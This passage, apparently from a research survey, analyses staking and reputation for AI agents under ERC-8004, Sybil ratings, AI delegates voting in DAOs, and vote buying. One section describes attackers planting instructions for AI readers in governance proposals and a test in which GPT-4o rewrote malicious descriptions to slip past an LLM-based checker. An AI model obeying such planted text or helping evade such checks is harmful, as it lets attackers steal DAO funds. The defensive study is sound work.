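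The simplified case overstates the profit from honesty because it leaves out the cost of quality. In the paper's full model, work of quality q receives feedback of √q and costs 0.125 × q². Keeping F at 0.81 would cost about $53,800 a period, more than the $43,200 fee, so an honest agent would let its reputation fall instead.

### What a stake adds, and when it backfires

For an agent that looks only at the current period, Gatta and colleagues derive a threshold above which stealing no longer pays at any reputation:

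s = (θ − f − k ÷ v(1, 1)) ÷ (1 − a).

With the numbers above, that is (0.7 − 0.06 − 0.05) ÷ 0.97, or about 61% of volume. But an agent that also counts its future fees needs a stake of just under 8% to stay honest, even with a perfect record. Reputation can replace most of the stake if the agent values future fees and customers remember the theft.

The 8% figure assumes that a thief always loses the stake. If the thief lost it only half the time, the stake would have to be about 27%. If the chance of losing it were below about 30%, no stake would be enough, because each dollar of stake costs an honest agent 3 cents a period, or 30 cents over time, which is more than a thief would expect to lose on that dollar. The lock-up cost did not affect the choice between honesty and cheating in the one-shot bond calculation, because the honest operator and the cheat paid the same amount.

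Even if slashing is certain, a higher stake can make theft more tempting when a is greater than 1 − β. If β is 0.975 and a is 0.05, an extra dollar of stake costs a thief $1 once, but costs an honest agent 5 cents every period, which has a present value of $2. For the agent with the strong record, the advantage of honesty over theft falls from about $1.25 million with no stake to $1.04 million with a 30% stake.

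This happens only above a certain volume. If the agent would steal again under its new name, the cutoff is β × v₀ ÷ (a − (1 − β)), where v₀ is the new name's volume. If it would work honestly under the new name, as it would here, that cutoff is multiplied by a, which gives $19,500.

The agent in this example still stays honest. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the simplified case, raising the stake never makes an agent that prefers honesty switch to theft. The proof assumes that honest work remains profitable after the cost of the stake (f > a × s). If a protocol demanded so large a stake that lock-up costs consumed the fee, honest agents could start stealing or leave the market. Gatta and colleagues leave this "over-staking" case to future work.

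Staking can also reduce quality. In the model, agents that always stay honest put in less effort as the stake rises, because each customer becomes less profitable. They also put in less effort as their reputation level rises, because they have less left to gain, but more as their reputation matures, because good ratings attract more business when a long history supports them.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, with reputations that change over time. Higher stakes and more patient agents generally reduced the range of reputations at which theft was worthwhile. With β at 0.9 and reputation closing only 0.1% of the gap to new feedback each period, raising the stake from zero to 30% eliminated that range. The simple formula predicted the boundary between honesty and theft almost exactly at that speed, but became less accurate as reputations changed faster. These results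 rest on assumed values, so they show which quantities matter, but not how often real agents would steal.

### Keeping a damaged name or taking a new one

A thief might also keep its old name and accept the bad rating. Suppose each period's feedback has a weight of 10%, and a theft counts as one rating of zero. For the agent with the strong record, F falls from 0.81 to 0.73, while M rises slightly because the agent is still active. Its volume drops only from $720,000 to $692,000, whereas under a new name it would start at $10,000.

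Gatta and colleagues therefore find that theft is generally more attractive when an established agent keeps its damaged name than when it has to restart. Their model imposes the restart, whereas a real operator can choose, so the finding doesn't rule out the usual worry about new names. The operator can keep the old name if customers forgive the theft and abandon it if they don't. However harshly customers rate the old name, the operator can always earn what a new one would bring, less the cost of restarting.

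Customers must treat newcomers badly to deter agents from cheating and starting again under a new name, as *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) argues. Suppose an established agent earns $1,000 a month, could steal $10,000 and can get a new name for free. If customers trusted newcomers as much as established agents, the agent would lose nothing by stealing. To deter the theft, customers would have to ensure that an agent with a new name loses at least $10,000 in income, for example by giving it no work for ten months. Every honest newcomer would lose the same income.

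Friedman and Resnick showed that, when people can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no other convention does much better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first. An entry fee would let customers trust newcomers from the start, but it would keep out honest ones who expected to earn too little to recover it. A refundable bond of $10,000 would cost honest entrants only $500 a year in lost interest at 5%, but someone would again have to prove fault before the bond could be taken.

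They also propose a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once, which would preserve privacy and still stop people from starting again under a new name. ERC-8004 has no such limit, and *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) observes that a registry entry is only as meaningful as it is costly to create.

### Who writes the ratings

The first months of ERC-8004 give little support for Gatta and colleagues' assumption that ratings reflect customers' real experience. Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on the three networks up to 13 May 2026.

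| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

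To find likely Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouped accounts with a common source. This can produce false alarms, since one exchange's wallet may send money to many unrelated customers. But accounts in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

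Changing a score takes very little. The contract can return a plain average, and it accepts numbers up to 10³⁸. An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 can reach 90 with a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. If the contract capped ratings at 100, the number of perfect ratings needed would be

existing ratings × (target − current average) ÷ (100 − target).

Here that is 20 × 10 ÷ 10 = 20 ratings, which would cost about 5 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that one more is enough to take the median agent past 90.

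An average may not mean much even without manipulation, because reviewers have used the registry to record scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Filtering by label only partly helps, since some reviewers use the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100.

The sums at stake were also small. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents. Many accounts may have been opened to qualify for free tokens, since *Web3 x AI Agents* found a pattern of registrations consistent with this. These figures therefore show that faking a reputation is cheap, but they don't measure how much customers have lost by trusting a fake one.

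Other counts show a similar pattern. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no ratings by 9 June 2026. In late November, the commercial tracker ASPERN reported that ten addresses had written 34% of 908,930 ratings. This concentration alone does not prove fraud, because an honest monitoring service might also rate thousands of agents.

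Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting the influence of each group of accounts with a common funder, and requiring proof of a payment or completed task. Proof of payment would make fake records more expensive but would not prevent them. Under ERC-8183, an operator could use three accounts to act as client, provider and evaluator, and pay itself $1,000 for an imaginary job. If the platform charged 1%, the fake record would cost $10 plus transaction fees. That is thousands of times the present cost on Base, but still cheap for an agent hoping to attract a $50,000 deposit.

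### A new model under an old name

Even genuine ratings may describe a different agent from the one now using the name. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the standard's signature does not cover the language model, although changing the model can substantially change the agent's behaviour. An owner can also sell the identity token, and another participant argued that past ratings then don't guarantee the buyer will get the same results.

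Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks with a 2% failure rate, and its operator switches to a cheaper model that fails 10% of the time. After another 100 tasks, the lifetime failure rate has risen only to about 2.7%. If each new task instead had a weight of 5%, the recorded rate would on average reach 7.1% after 20 tasks. But faster updating also lets an operator repair its reputation sooner after cheating, so a single score can't both register a change of model quickly and keep reflecting a theft for a long time.

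*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes identities that the owner can't transfer. This would stop the sale of the token, but not the sale of the key that controls it or a change of model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should also link the operator, the model or software version, the agent's permissions and its past behaviour. A later post in the *ERC-8004* thread suggests using the Validation Registry to certify the code and the environment in which it runs. The proofs and secure hardware described earlier could supply the evidence for this. A full record would also have to cover the prompt and tools, since a change of wording alone changed how models bid.

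Keeping separate records for the operator and for each model version would make the evidence easier to interpret. The operator's record would show whether it had kept its promises and compensated customers, and would carry over when it changed models. Each model version's record would show how often that version made errors or took risks that users had not wanted, and a new record would start after every update. An honest operator that replaced its model every month would therefore always be running a model with less than a month of history. It could first gather evidence about ordinary errors by testing the new version on small tasks.

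## AI delegates in DAO votes

Rating an agent's votes is harder than checking whether it delivered a report on time. The right vote depends on what the user wants, and people use such agents so that they don't have to study every proposal. Few token holders study them. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a 2026 blog retrospective, puts average turnout in most DAOs below 20%.

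### From a user's preferences to a vote

The best-documented AI delegates belong to Event Horizon, a project that served the DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's token, ARB, carries the votes. In its forum updates, Event Horizon (2024) described a process with four steps:

1. The user answers a few questions, which takes under two minutes, and can refine the answers later in a chat.
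2. The agent reads the proposal and, in later versions, the forum debate about it.
3. The agent picks an option and writes down its reasons.
4. The user can see the planned vote in advance and tell the agent to vote differently.

The written reasons can help a user spot a misunderstanding, but they don't prove that the agent represents its user well. In one summary, Event Horizon grouped 78 supporting votes under a single rationale about building the community. The users may have shared that view, or the model may have produced the same argument for all of them. In the bidding experiments described earlier, changes in what models wrote did not correspond to changes in how well they bid.

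Several parties could override an agent:

| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| The user | Tell the agent how to vote, or change its instructions |
| Event Horizon | Freeze agents that looked like Sybil identities |
| An oversight committee | Change the combined vote to "abstain", if three of its five members agreed |
| The DAO | Take the voting power back |

Users can override an agent's vote only if they are paying attention and the software carries out the override. One user wrote on the forum that every attempt to override an agent's vote had failed. The committee could stop a hijacked or rigged vote, but it could not correct an agent that had misread one person's wishes.

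An agent could also ask its user when it is unsure. If the user cares only about money, a question is worth asking when

chance that the agent is wrong × chance that this vote decides the result × user's loss from the wrong result > cost of answering.

Suppose a user holds $500 of tokens, a bad proposal would cut their value by 10%, and the agent is 70% sure of the right vote. If the vote has a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive, the expected loss from voting without asking the user is 0.3 × 0.0001 × $50, or about a seventh of a cent. The agent should therefore never ask, and small holders rarely vote for the same reason. A designer who wants the agent to represent users accurately must make that a separate goal, for example by having the agent ask whenever it is less than 80% sure and the proposal would spend more than 1% of the treasury. This rule requires accurate confidence figures,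 because an agent that always reports 95% confidence would never ask.

In February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed using personal AI agents to vote in DAOs. According to *Lessons Learned*, each agent would be trained on one person's preferences and cast that person's votes autonomously. If each agent voted only with its user's tokens, a bad agent would miscast only those votes.

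The NEAR blockchain project planned to move in stages from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually to an "AI CEO". Its voting system, House of Stake, was live by spring 2026 and is funded by new tokens equal to 0.5% of the supply each year. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* calls it a credible live experiment in introducing AI gradually, but cites no vote by an AI delegate there. The launch of House of Stake therefore doesn't show that NEAR has begun using AI delegates.

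### A delegate that agrees with the majority

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The system collected each proposal's text, the forum debate, the pattern of votes and the market's reaction. GPT-4o mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026, then chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth.

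The AI delegate's choice matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for people who had voted at least five times. But most of these votes were lopsided. The winning option received a mean of 94% of the voting power and a median of 99%. A delegate that always voted yes would do well in such a sample, matching 90% of the outcomes if 90% of the proposals passed.

Capponi and colleagues do not report the pass rate or test a delegate that always votes yes. They label 2,553 of the two-option proposals "change = yes" and the other 398 "change = no". A note under the table defines these labels by what each proposal called for, in which case they don't give the pass rate. If the labels instead describe the outcomes, a delegate that always backed change would have matched 86.5% of them, compared with 94.3% for the AI.

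Close votes are a better test. In 156 votes, the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, and the AI matched 54.2% of these outcomes. Among the 118 of these votes with two options, it matched 58.1%, which is not clearly better than chance.

The debate and the running vote count added little. The AI matched 91.7% of outcomes using only the information available when a proposal opened. Its choices were also followed by price rises hardly more often than the DAOs' own. In the largest group, token prices rose after 45.9% of the decisions the AI supported and 45.7% of those the DAOs made.

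An agent can also agree with the majority while misrepresenting its user. Suppose 90 of 100 equal holders support every proposal and ten oppose every one. An agent that always votes yes matches every outcome but would misrepresent any of the ten opponents every time it voted for them. The opponents also lower the average human agreement with outcomes, even though they make no mistakes. DAO-AI pursued a single goal, growth, and had no information about any individual's preferences, so its score can't measure how well it would represent a particular user.

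### Event Horizon's seven million votes

In September 2024, the Arbitrum DAO delegated 7 million ARB from its treasury, then worth about $3.5 million, to a pool run by Event Horizon. The delegation was to last a year. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) argued that small holders don't vote because their votes make no difference, and that a say in how a large block votes would give them a reason to take part. Anyone who passed an identity check could claim a free, non-transferable pass that let them vote on how the pool would cast its votes.

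An earlier version of the plan, Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, explains the procedure. Event Horizon copied each Arbitrum proposal to its own site, where passholders voted. Their vote closed 24 hours before Arbitrum's, and all the pool's votes then went to the winning option. If 15 people voted and split eight to seven, all 7 million votes went to the option with eight, so one person changing sides would have reversed the pool's entire vote.

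The team had hoped for about 2,600 voters, but in the first six months 10 to 15 voted on each proposal. In December 2024 it suggested that 500 AI agents acting for their owners might represent the community better than 20 people voting by hand. It moved all voting to agents early in 2025, and within weeks there were about 150 agents.

Event Horizon calculated that each voter by then represented about 43,000 ARB, roughly as much as the 65th-largest voter in the DAO. This was the average share of a fixed pool, so it shrank as agents joined. With 15 voters, the same calculation gives 467,000 ARB each. Because the pool voted as a block, an agent on the losing side had no influence on how its share was used.

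*Lessons Learned* credits more than 200 agents with processing over $204 million in votes. But Event Horizon had already reported that total in October 2024, before it had any voting agents. The total also covered several DAOs and counted the same tokens again at each vote.

### The Sybil incident and the promise to abstain

Shortly before the team explained its move to agents, someone used Sybil identities to influence a pool vote in which about 30 accounts took part. Event Horizon suspected a troll from among the DAO's delegates and blamed an identity check that was too easy to pass. It responded with several measures:

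- All votes now had to go through agents, which the team could freeze.
- The team tracked internet addresses and blocked common services for hiding them.
- It could read users' chats with their agents and look for suspicious similarities.
- The people holding the veto would have 22 hours to act after a pool vote closed, and would receive a warning if many votes arrived at the last minute.

These measures gave the operator considerable power over the voters, including access to their reasons. The team acknowledged the centralisation but considered it justified because users had paid nothing for their voting power.

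The team also argued that the pool would become harder to capture as honest agents joined, but that depends on how the honest agents vote. If 150 of them split 80 to 70, an attacker needs only 11 fake agents to reverse the result and redirect all 7 million votes. If they split 140 to 10, the attacker needs 131.

A committee of five, one of whom came from Event Horizon, originally held the veto. By the mid-term report, it had passed to the Multisig Support Service (MSS), a group of elected signers who held funds for several Arbitrum programmes. As a further safeguard, the team suggested that the pool abstain from contentious votes it was likely to decide.

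This would have limited the harm from fake accounts, model errors and a dishonest operator. It would also have defeated the pool's purpose, because its members would have had a say only when it made no difference to the result. The rule would also have been hard to apply. Suppose a proposal leads by 10 million votes a day before the deadline. The pool's 7 million votes can't reverse that lead, so the pool votes against. If other delegates then add 5 million votes against, the pool's votes will have decided the result.

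### The dispute over the mandate

A delegate called the move to agents "simply unacceptable" and asked for a new vote. The delegate argued that the DAO had approved a plan to bring in people with something to say, and that their absence showed that voting power did not create interest.

Event Horizon replied that its mission had always been to increase participation, and that the pool, its members and its rules had not changed. In its view, telling an agent to vote yes is no different from pressing a button marked "yes". The team had learned from dozens of calls with users that people cared but lacked time for long forum debates, calls and repeated votes. It had first tried to motivate them with more voting power, and was now making participation easier. It also insisted that each agent should act for a real person or organisation.

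The comparison with a button holds for a user who instructs the agent on each proposal. It is weaker for a user who answered a few questions once, because the agent must infer what those answers imply for a proposal the user has never seen.

In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* offered the DAO three choices: keep the delegation at 7 million ARB, cut it to 100,000, or end it. L2BEAT, a research group that had voted for the original plan, liked the idea of AI agents but thought the DAO should approve the change and that the experiment should not be able to swing votes. Event Horizon supported the proposal. The DAO was struggling to reach its quorum, and some delegates worried about losing 7 million reliable votes, which counted towards it whether or not they represented anyone.

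SEEDGov, a delegate that replied in the same thread, backed the cut and asked who controlled the 187 agents then active, given that only 18 people had voted in December. Others objected that the DAO had never agreed to the new direction. In the pool's own vote, 189 votes were for the cut, 25 for keeping the full amount and three for ending the delegation, with one abstention. The result doesn't prove that the agents were independent of their operator's interests, because the operator had publicly endorsed the cut. The agents could have been following their users, the forum or the operator.

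The cut to 100,000 ARB won the most support, according to a later post in the thread. Arbitrum MSS's *MSS for Arbitrum* records the return of the other 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. The MSS closed in June 2025 and passed the remaining 100,000 ARB to the Arbitrum Foundation, which ended the delegation and returned the tokens to the treasury between 1 April and the end of June 2026. Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) shows the tokens still in place on 1 April, although *Lessons Learned* dates the end of the delegation to around September 2025, when the original year was up.

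### Paying for votes or for representation

Arbitrum granted Event Horizon 200,000 ARB in five equal parts, for launching the passes, keeping the system working, improving sign-up, reporting results and a service fee. None of the grant was paid per vote, but the team still had good reason to raise turnout, because its reports were to count voters and the delegation needed a new vote after a year. Agents were a cheap way to raise turnout.

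Even when the operator is honest, turnout no longer measures whether users are engaged, because an agent keeps voting until someone stops it. A user who loses interest the day after setting one up still counts as a voter a year later. Event Horizon planned to ask users afterwards whether they agreed with their agents' votes, but it also treated continued use as a sign of satisfaction, which would count users who had forgotten about their agents as satisfied. A dishonest operator could also create agents for people who don't exist, or change every agent's instructions at once.

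Event Horizon defended agents by asking whether a DAO would rather have ten people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that matched their users' wishes 90% of the time. The agents are much better if the ten people are chosen at random and the agents' errors are independent. Suppose 55% of users oppose a proposal. A majority of the ten people will support it about 26% of the time. If each agent has a 10% chance of error, whichever way its user would vote, about 54% of the agents will vote against the proposal, and the chance of the wrong result is negligible.

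The answer changes if the errors favour one side. For example, agents might vote yes for every user who supports a proposal, but also for 20% of the users who oppose it.

| | Users | Agents voting yes | Agents voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the proposal | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Oppose the proposal | 5,500 | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,600 | 4,400 |

The agents vote correctly for 89% of users, yet a proposal that most users oppose passes with 56% of the vote. Supporters usually write the proposals, so a model that relies on the proposal's text could easily be biased towards approval. Errors shared by many agents running on the same model can have the same effect, as a later section explains.

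A DAO that wants AI delegates to represent their users has to measure how well they do so. It could ask a random sample of users how they would vote before they see their agents' choices. If the agents match their users' preferences 90% of the time, a sample of 100 users will usually give an estimate within about six points of that figure. Payment should depend on how much the agents outperform a simple rule such as always voting yes, which would score 85% on a proposal that 85% of users support. Someone other than the agents' operator should also check that the sampled users are real people, because the operator could otherwise fill in the survey itself.

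### Proposals whose code does something else

An agent that knows exactly what its user wants can still vote for a proposal that steals funds, because voters read the proposal's description but the contract executes the proposal's code. Nothing in the usual process forces the two to match.

*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Pepe Cash, a small DAO. The attacker's proposal had a description that closely copied an earlier, legitimate proposal and promised to move about 4 trillion tokens to a marketing wallet, but its code sent about 12.6 trillion to an address the proposer controlled. Cai and colleagues found that mismatches between description and code played a central part in 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAO governance since 2016, with losses of about $201 million.

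An AI delegate that reads only a proposal's description can't tell whether the code does what the description says, and neither can a human voter who reads only the description. DAO-AI's inputs included each proposal's title, text and options, but not its code. Event Horizon's agents worked from the proposal and the forum debate, and the team's updates don't mention simulating the code.

Cai and colleagues built a system that can check a proposal before the vote ends:

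1. It copies the state of the blockchain just after someone submits the proposal.
2. On this copy, it simulates the vote, any timelock and the execution, and records every action that the code takes.
3. For each action, a language model must quote the passage in the description that justifies it.
4. For risky actions, such as transfers or changes of ownership, the passage must give an address, an amount or a named operation.

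The third step made a large difference. In a test on 144 proposals, the researchers first asked each model whether the code did anything harmful or hidden that the description did not mention, then asked for a quotation for each action.

| Model | Mismatches found, simple question | Mismatches found, quotation for each action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 64.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 93.7% |
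| Claude Fable 5 | 35.1% | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.0% | 92.0% |

A newer model was not reliably better at the simple question, so switching a delegate to a newer model would not be enough to fix the problem. The more demanding method also raised more false alarms with some models. For example, Kimi K3's warnings were right 75.9% of the time with the simple question and 62.0% with quotations.

The full system, with the stricter rule for risky actions, found 98.3% of the mismatches in a set of 3,864 proposals, and 81.7% of its warnings were right. Experts had labelled 893 of the proposals as mismatched, so the system would miss about 15 mismatches and raise about 197 false alarms. Cai and colleagues also searched more than 10,000 executed proposals and found 69 previously unreported ones with clear malicious intent, nine of which the projects had confirmed. Another 475 had descriptions too careless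 for voters to make an informed decision.

Attackers also write the text that the model reads. They can include instructions aimed at AI readers, the kind of hijacking that emptied the Grok-linked wallet, or use wording vague enough to cover almost anything. Cai and colleagues give the example of a proposal that transfers ownership of a contract. A model that checks the description only loosely might accept "management responsibilities may be adjusted as needed" as disclosure of the transfer. If an agent also reads forum comments, anyone who can post there can try to manipulate it.

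To test their system against such tricks, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 84 malicious descriptions that the system had caught. An attempt succeeded if it got past the system and would have misled a simulated voter. About 20% succeeded when the attacker knew the general method, and about 30% when the attacker had the exact prompt. Adding rules based on earlier attacks did not help. On proposals reserved for the final test, the original system stopped 77.8% of attacks and the version with extra rules stopped 66.7%.

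A delegate could vote against every proposal such a system flags, but on these figures it would wrongly oppose about one in 15 honest proposals. Cai and colleagues instead intend the warnings for human reviewers. Since the code is the same for every voter, a DAO could pay one reviewer to examine each flagged proposal during the voting period, and every delegate could use the result. Users would then only need to answer questions that depend on their own preferences.

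## Strategic voting, vote buying and decision markets

Even when an AI delegate knows exactly what its user wants, voting honestly may not serve the user best. Suppose 100 voters with equal voting power in a DAO must choose whether to lend idle funds in a new market (A), lend them in an existing one (B) or keep them as cash (C). Each votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins.

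| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | C | A |
| 35 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 40 votes, and B's supporters get their last choice. If they vote for C instead, C wins by 60 to 40. B finishes last either way, although it would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 in separate two-way votes.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

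Changing the voting rule can't remove every opportunity for strategic voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that accepts every possible ranking from each voter, picks one winner without chance, and lets each of at least three options win in some circumstances. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator whose first choice always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard proved a similar result for ballots that contain scores or other information instead of rankings.

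A designer can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. If the rule draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, voting honestly is always the best strategy, but a single eccentric voter may decide where the money goes. The theorem also doesn't apply to the second-price auction, which doesn't have to handle every possible preference because its bidders care only about whether they win and what they pay.

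Votes on a number can avoid strategic voting in a similar way. Suppose five equal voters want to cap a risky market at 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 10% of deposits, and each prefers a cap closer to its own figure. If the DAO adopts the median, the cap is 5%, and the voter who wants 8% can't raise it by asking for 20%. If the DAO adopts the average, honest votes give a cap of 5.8%, but the voter who wants 8% can get it by asking for 19%.

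### How strategy returns to yes-or-no votes

A single yes-or-no majority vote has only two outcomes, so the theorem does not apply. Voting for the side you prefer can only help that side, so honest voting is a dominant strategy. But DAOs rarely use majority rule on its own. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, an Arbitrum proposal needs both more than 50% of votes in favour and a quorum. As in the earlier quorum example, opponents can help a proposal pass if votes against it count towards the quorum. Counting only votes in favour towards the quorum would solve that problem.

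The order in which a DAO votes on options can also reward strategic voting. Suppose three equal blocs rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In two-way votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the DAO first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, C wins, which is the first bloc's last choice. That bloc does better by voting for B in the first round, even though it prefers A, because B then beats C. An agent that considered each vote separately would miss this strategy.

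Proposals can also pass as a bundle when each would fail alone. The table gives the value of two proposals to three equal voters.

| Voter | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Second | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Third | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each proposal would lose by two votes to one on its own, but the bundle wins by two to one and leaves the group worse off. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) warn in *DAO Decentralization* that bundles often hide unpopular proposals among popular ones.

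### Being honest with a strategic agent

A user can tell an agent their true preferences and let it vote strategically. In the first example, a supporter of B reports the ranking B-C-A, and the agent votes for C because it forecasts that B will lose. If the user had claimed to prefer C, the agent would have voted for C even when B had a chance. The user therefore does best by being honest with the agent if the agent is faithful and forecasts well, much as the revelation principle suggests.

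The theorem still applies to this arrangement, because the users, their agents and the ballot together form another voting rule with three outcomes. If the agents learn what other users have reported and respond to it, a user may gain by lying to their own agent to influence the other agents. Keeping reports private therefore gives users more reason to be honest.

Strategic voting also makes a disloyal agent harder to detect. If an agent votes for C on behalf of a user who supports B, the vote could be good strategy, a mistake or the result of a bribe. An agent could record its forecast before each vote so that its user can later compare a series of forecasts with the results.

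### Splitting accounts under quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people express how strongly they feel. Each voter has a budget of credits, and n votes cost n² credits. The first vote costs one credit and the tenth costs 19, so a voter has to care a great deal to keep buying. But anyone who can open several accounts can avoid the rising price. With 100 credits:

| Accounts | Credits in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
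|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Under quadratic voting, splitting a budget equally among k accounts multiplies the total number of votes by √k. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable identity check, and the Sybil incident at Event Horizon shows that such checks can fail.

Token-weighted voting gives holders no reason to split or pool their tokens, because 100 tokens carry 100 votes whether they sit in one account or four. Holders would gain by splitting if small accounts got extra weight per token, and by pooling if large accounts did. However, anyone can still gain influence under token-weighted voting by buying tokens or paying token holders for their votes.

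Even perfect identity checks would not prevent vote buying under quadratic voting, because a large holder could pay verified people to vote with parts of its holding. Austgen and colleagues show that quadratic voting can also make bribery cheaper. Suppose one holder has 10,000 tokens and 100 others have 100 each. Each small holder has 0.5% of the votes under token weighting, but 0.91% if each account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. If small holders still sell at the same price, the same bribe buys 1.8 times as large a share of the votes. They might charge more if they care about the result, because their votes matter more.

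### Why votes can be so cheap

A voter who is unlikely to decide the result loses little by selling their vote. In the earlier example, the AI delegate's user held $500 of tokens, with $50 at stake and a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive. Selling that vote would cost the user half a cent on average. If 100,000 people were in the same position, a buyer could pay 50,001 of them one cent each and cause the whole group to lose $5 million for about $500, even though each sale would be sensible for the seller. In practice, transaction fees and voters' scruples would raise the price.

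Large holders are more likely to decide the outcome of a vote, so Austgen and colleagues conclude that a given number of votes costs less to buy from many small holders than from a few large ones. Spreading tokens widely, as most DAOs want to do, therefore makes bribery cheaper, though the buyer must deal with more people.

A contract can handle all those deals. The buyer deposits money, each seller votes as instructed, and the contract checks the public votes and pays the sellers. Austgen and colleagues also built a working "Dark DAO", which uses secure hardware to buy votes in Ethereum DAOs while keeping the sellers' identities secret. In 2023 they did not consider such schemes a current threat, because DAOs were still too centralised to make bribing many small holders worthwhile.

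### Votes for sale at Arbitrum

Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi, which openly sells the combined votes one proposal at a time. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) dates its best-known sale to 6 April 2025. In the forum thread *DAO Discussion*, the Arbitrum Foundation reported that the buyer paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election to an oversight committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15% of their value. LobbyFi had estimated that the seat would pay its holder about 66 ETH. In an earlier vote, 20.1 million votes sold for 0.0652 ETH.

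blocmates reported that the purchase secured the seat, but a later post in *DAO Discussion* shows that it only lifted the candidate into the top five, and there were three seats. The candidate had not asked for the votes and could not confirm receiving them, because the ballots were secret. Secrecy didn't prevent the sale, since LobbyFi cast the votes itself and the buyer trusted it to deliver.

Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes LobbyFi's two sales methods. A buyer can take all the votes at a fixed price, or rival groups can bid and the side that offers the most gets all the votes. If no bid reaches the minimum, LobbyFi abstains, which still counts towards the quorum. Its staff decide which proposals to sell votes on, and by default they vote against any they consider harmful. The DAO's protection against a malicious buyer therefore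 depends partly on the judgement of the firm selling the votes.

The firm blockful tested that protection in late 2025 by buying votes for itself in the election to Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency upgrades and veto proposals. According to its thread, blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, it announced the purchase and promised to resign if elected. A reply in the thread gave the price as 1.4 ETH. Delegates who had been holding back votes then pushed blockful out of the winning places. A buyer who kept quiet might have faced less resistance. blockful estimated that guaranteeing one seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth $8.5 million, although blocking an emergency upgrade would take four of the 12 seats.

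Seizing the treasury would be much harder. Colebrander and Nave estimated that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to force through a malicious proposal, while vote markets and token lenders could supply about 75 million. They rated such attacks moderately feasible. Arbitrum lowered its quorum twice in 2025.

The Arbitrum Foundation wanted to discourage vote buying, but many delegates argued that a ban would only hide it. Public sales had at least let them see the purchase and respond. Another suggestion was to cap how many votes one voter could give to any candidate. A cap of 10 million would have restricted the April purchase, but LobbyFi could have avoided the cap by splitting the delegated tokens between two accounts.

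### Secret ballots when a key or an agent is for sale

A secret ballot makes bribery harder only if voters can't prove how they voted. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) distinguishes ordinary ballot secrecy from two stronger properties. Receipt-freeness means that voters can't prove to someone else how they voted. Coercion resistance means that they can't do so even if that person takes an active part while they vote.

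Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, or MACI, is Ethereum software for votes without receipts. Its design comes from Vitalik Buterin's forum post *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*:

1. Each eligible voter registers a public key.
2. Voters post encrypted messages on the blockchain. A message either casts a vote or replaces the voter's key.
3. A coordinator decrypts the messages in order and ignores any that a voter signed with an outdated key.
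4. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the count followed the rules.

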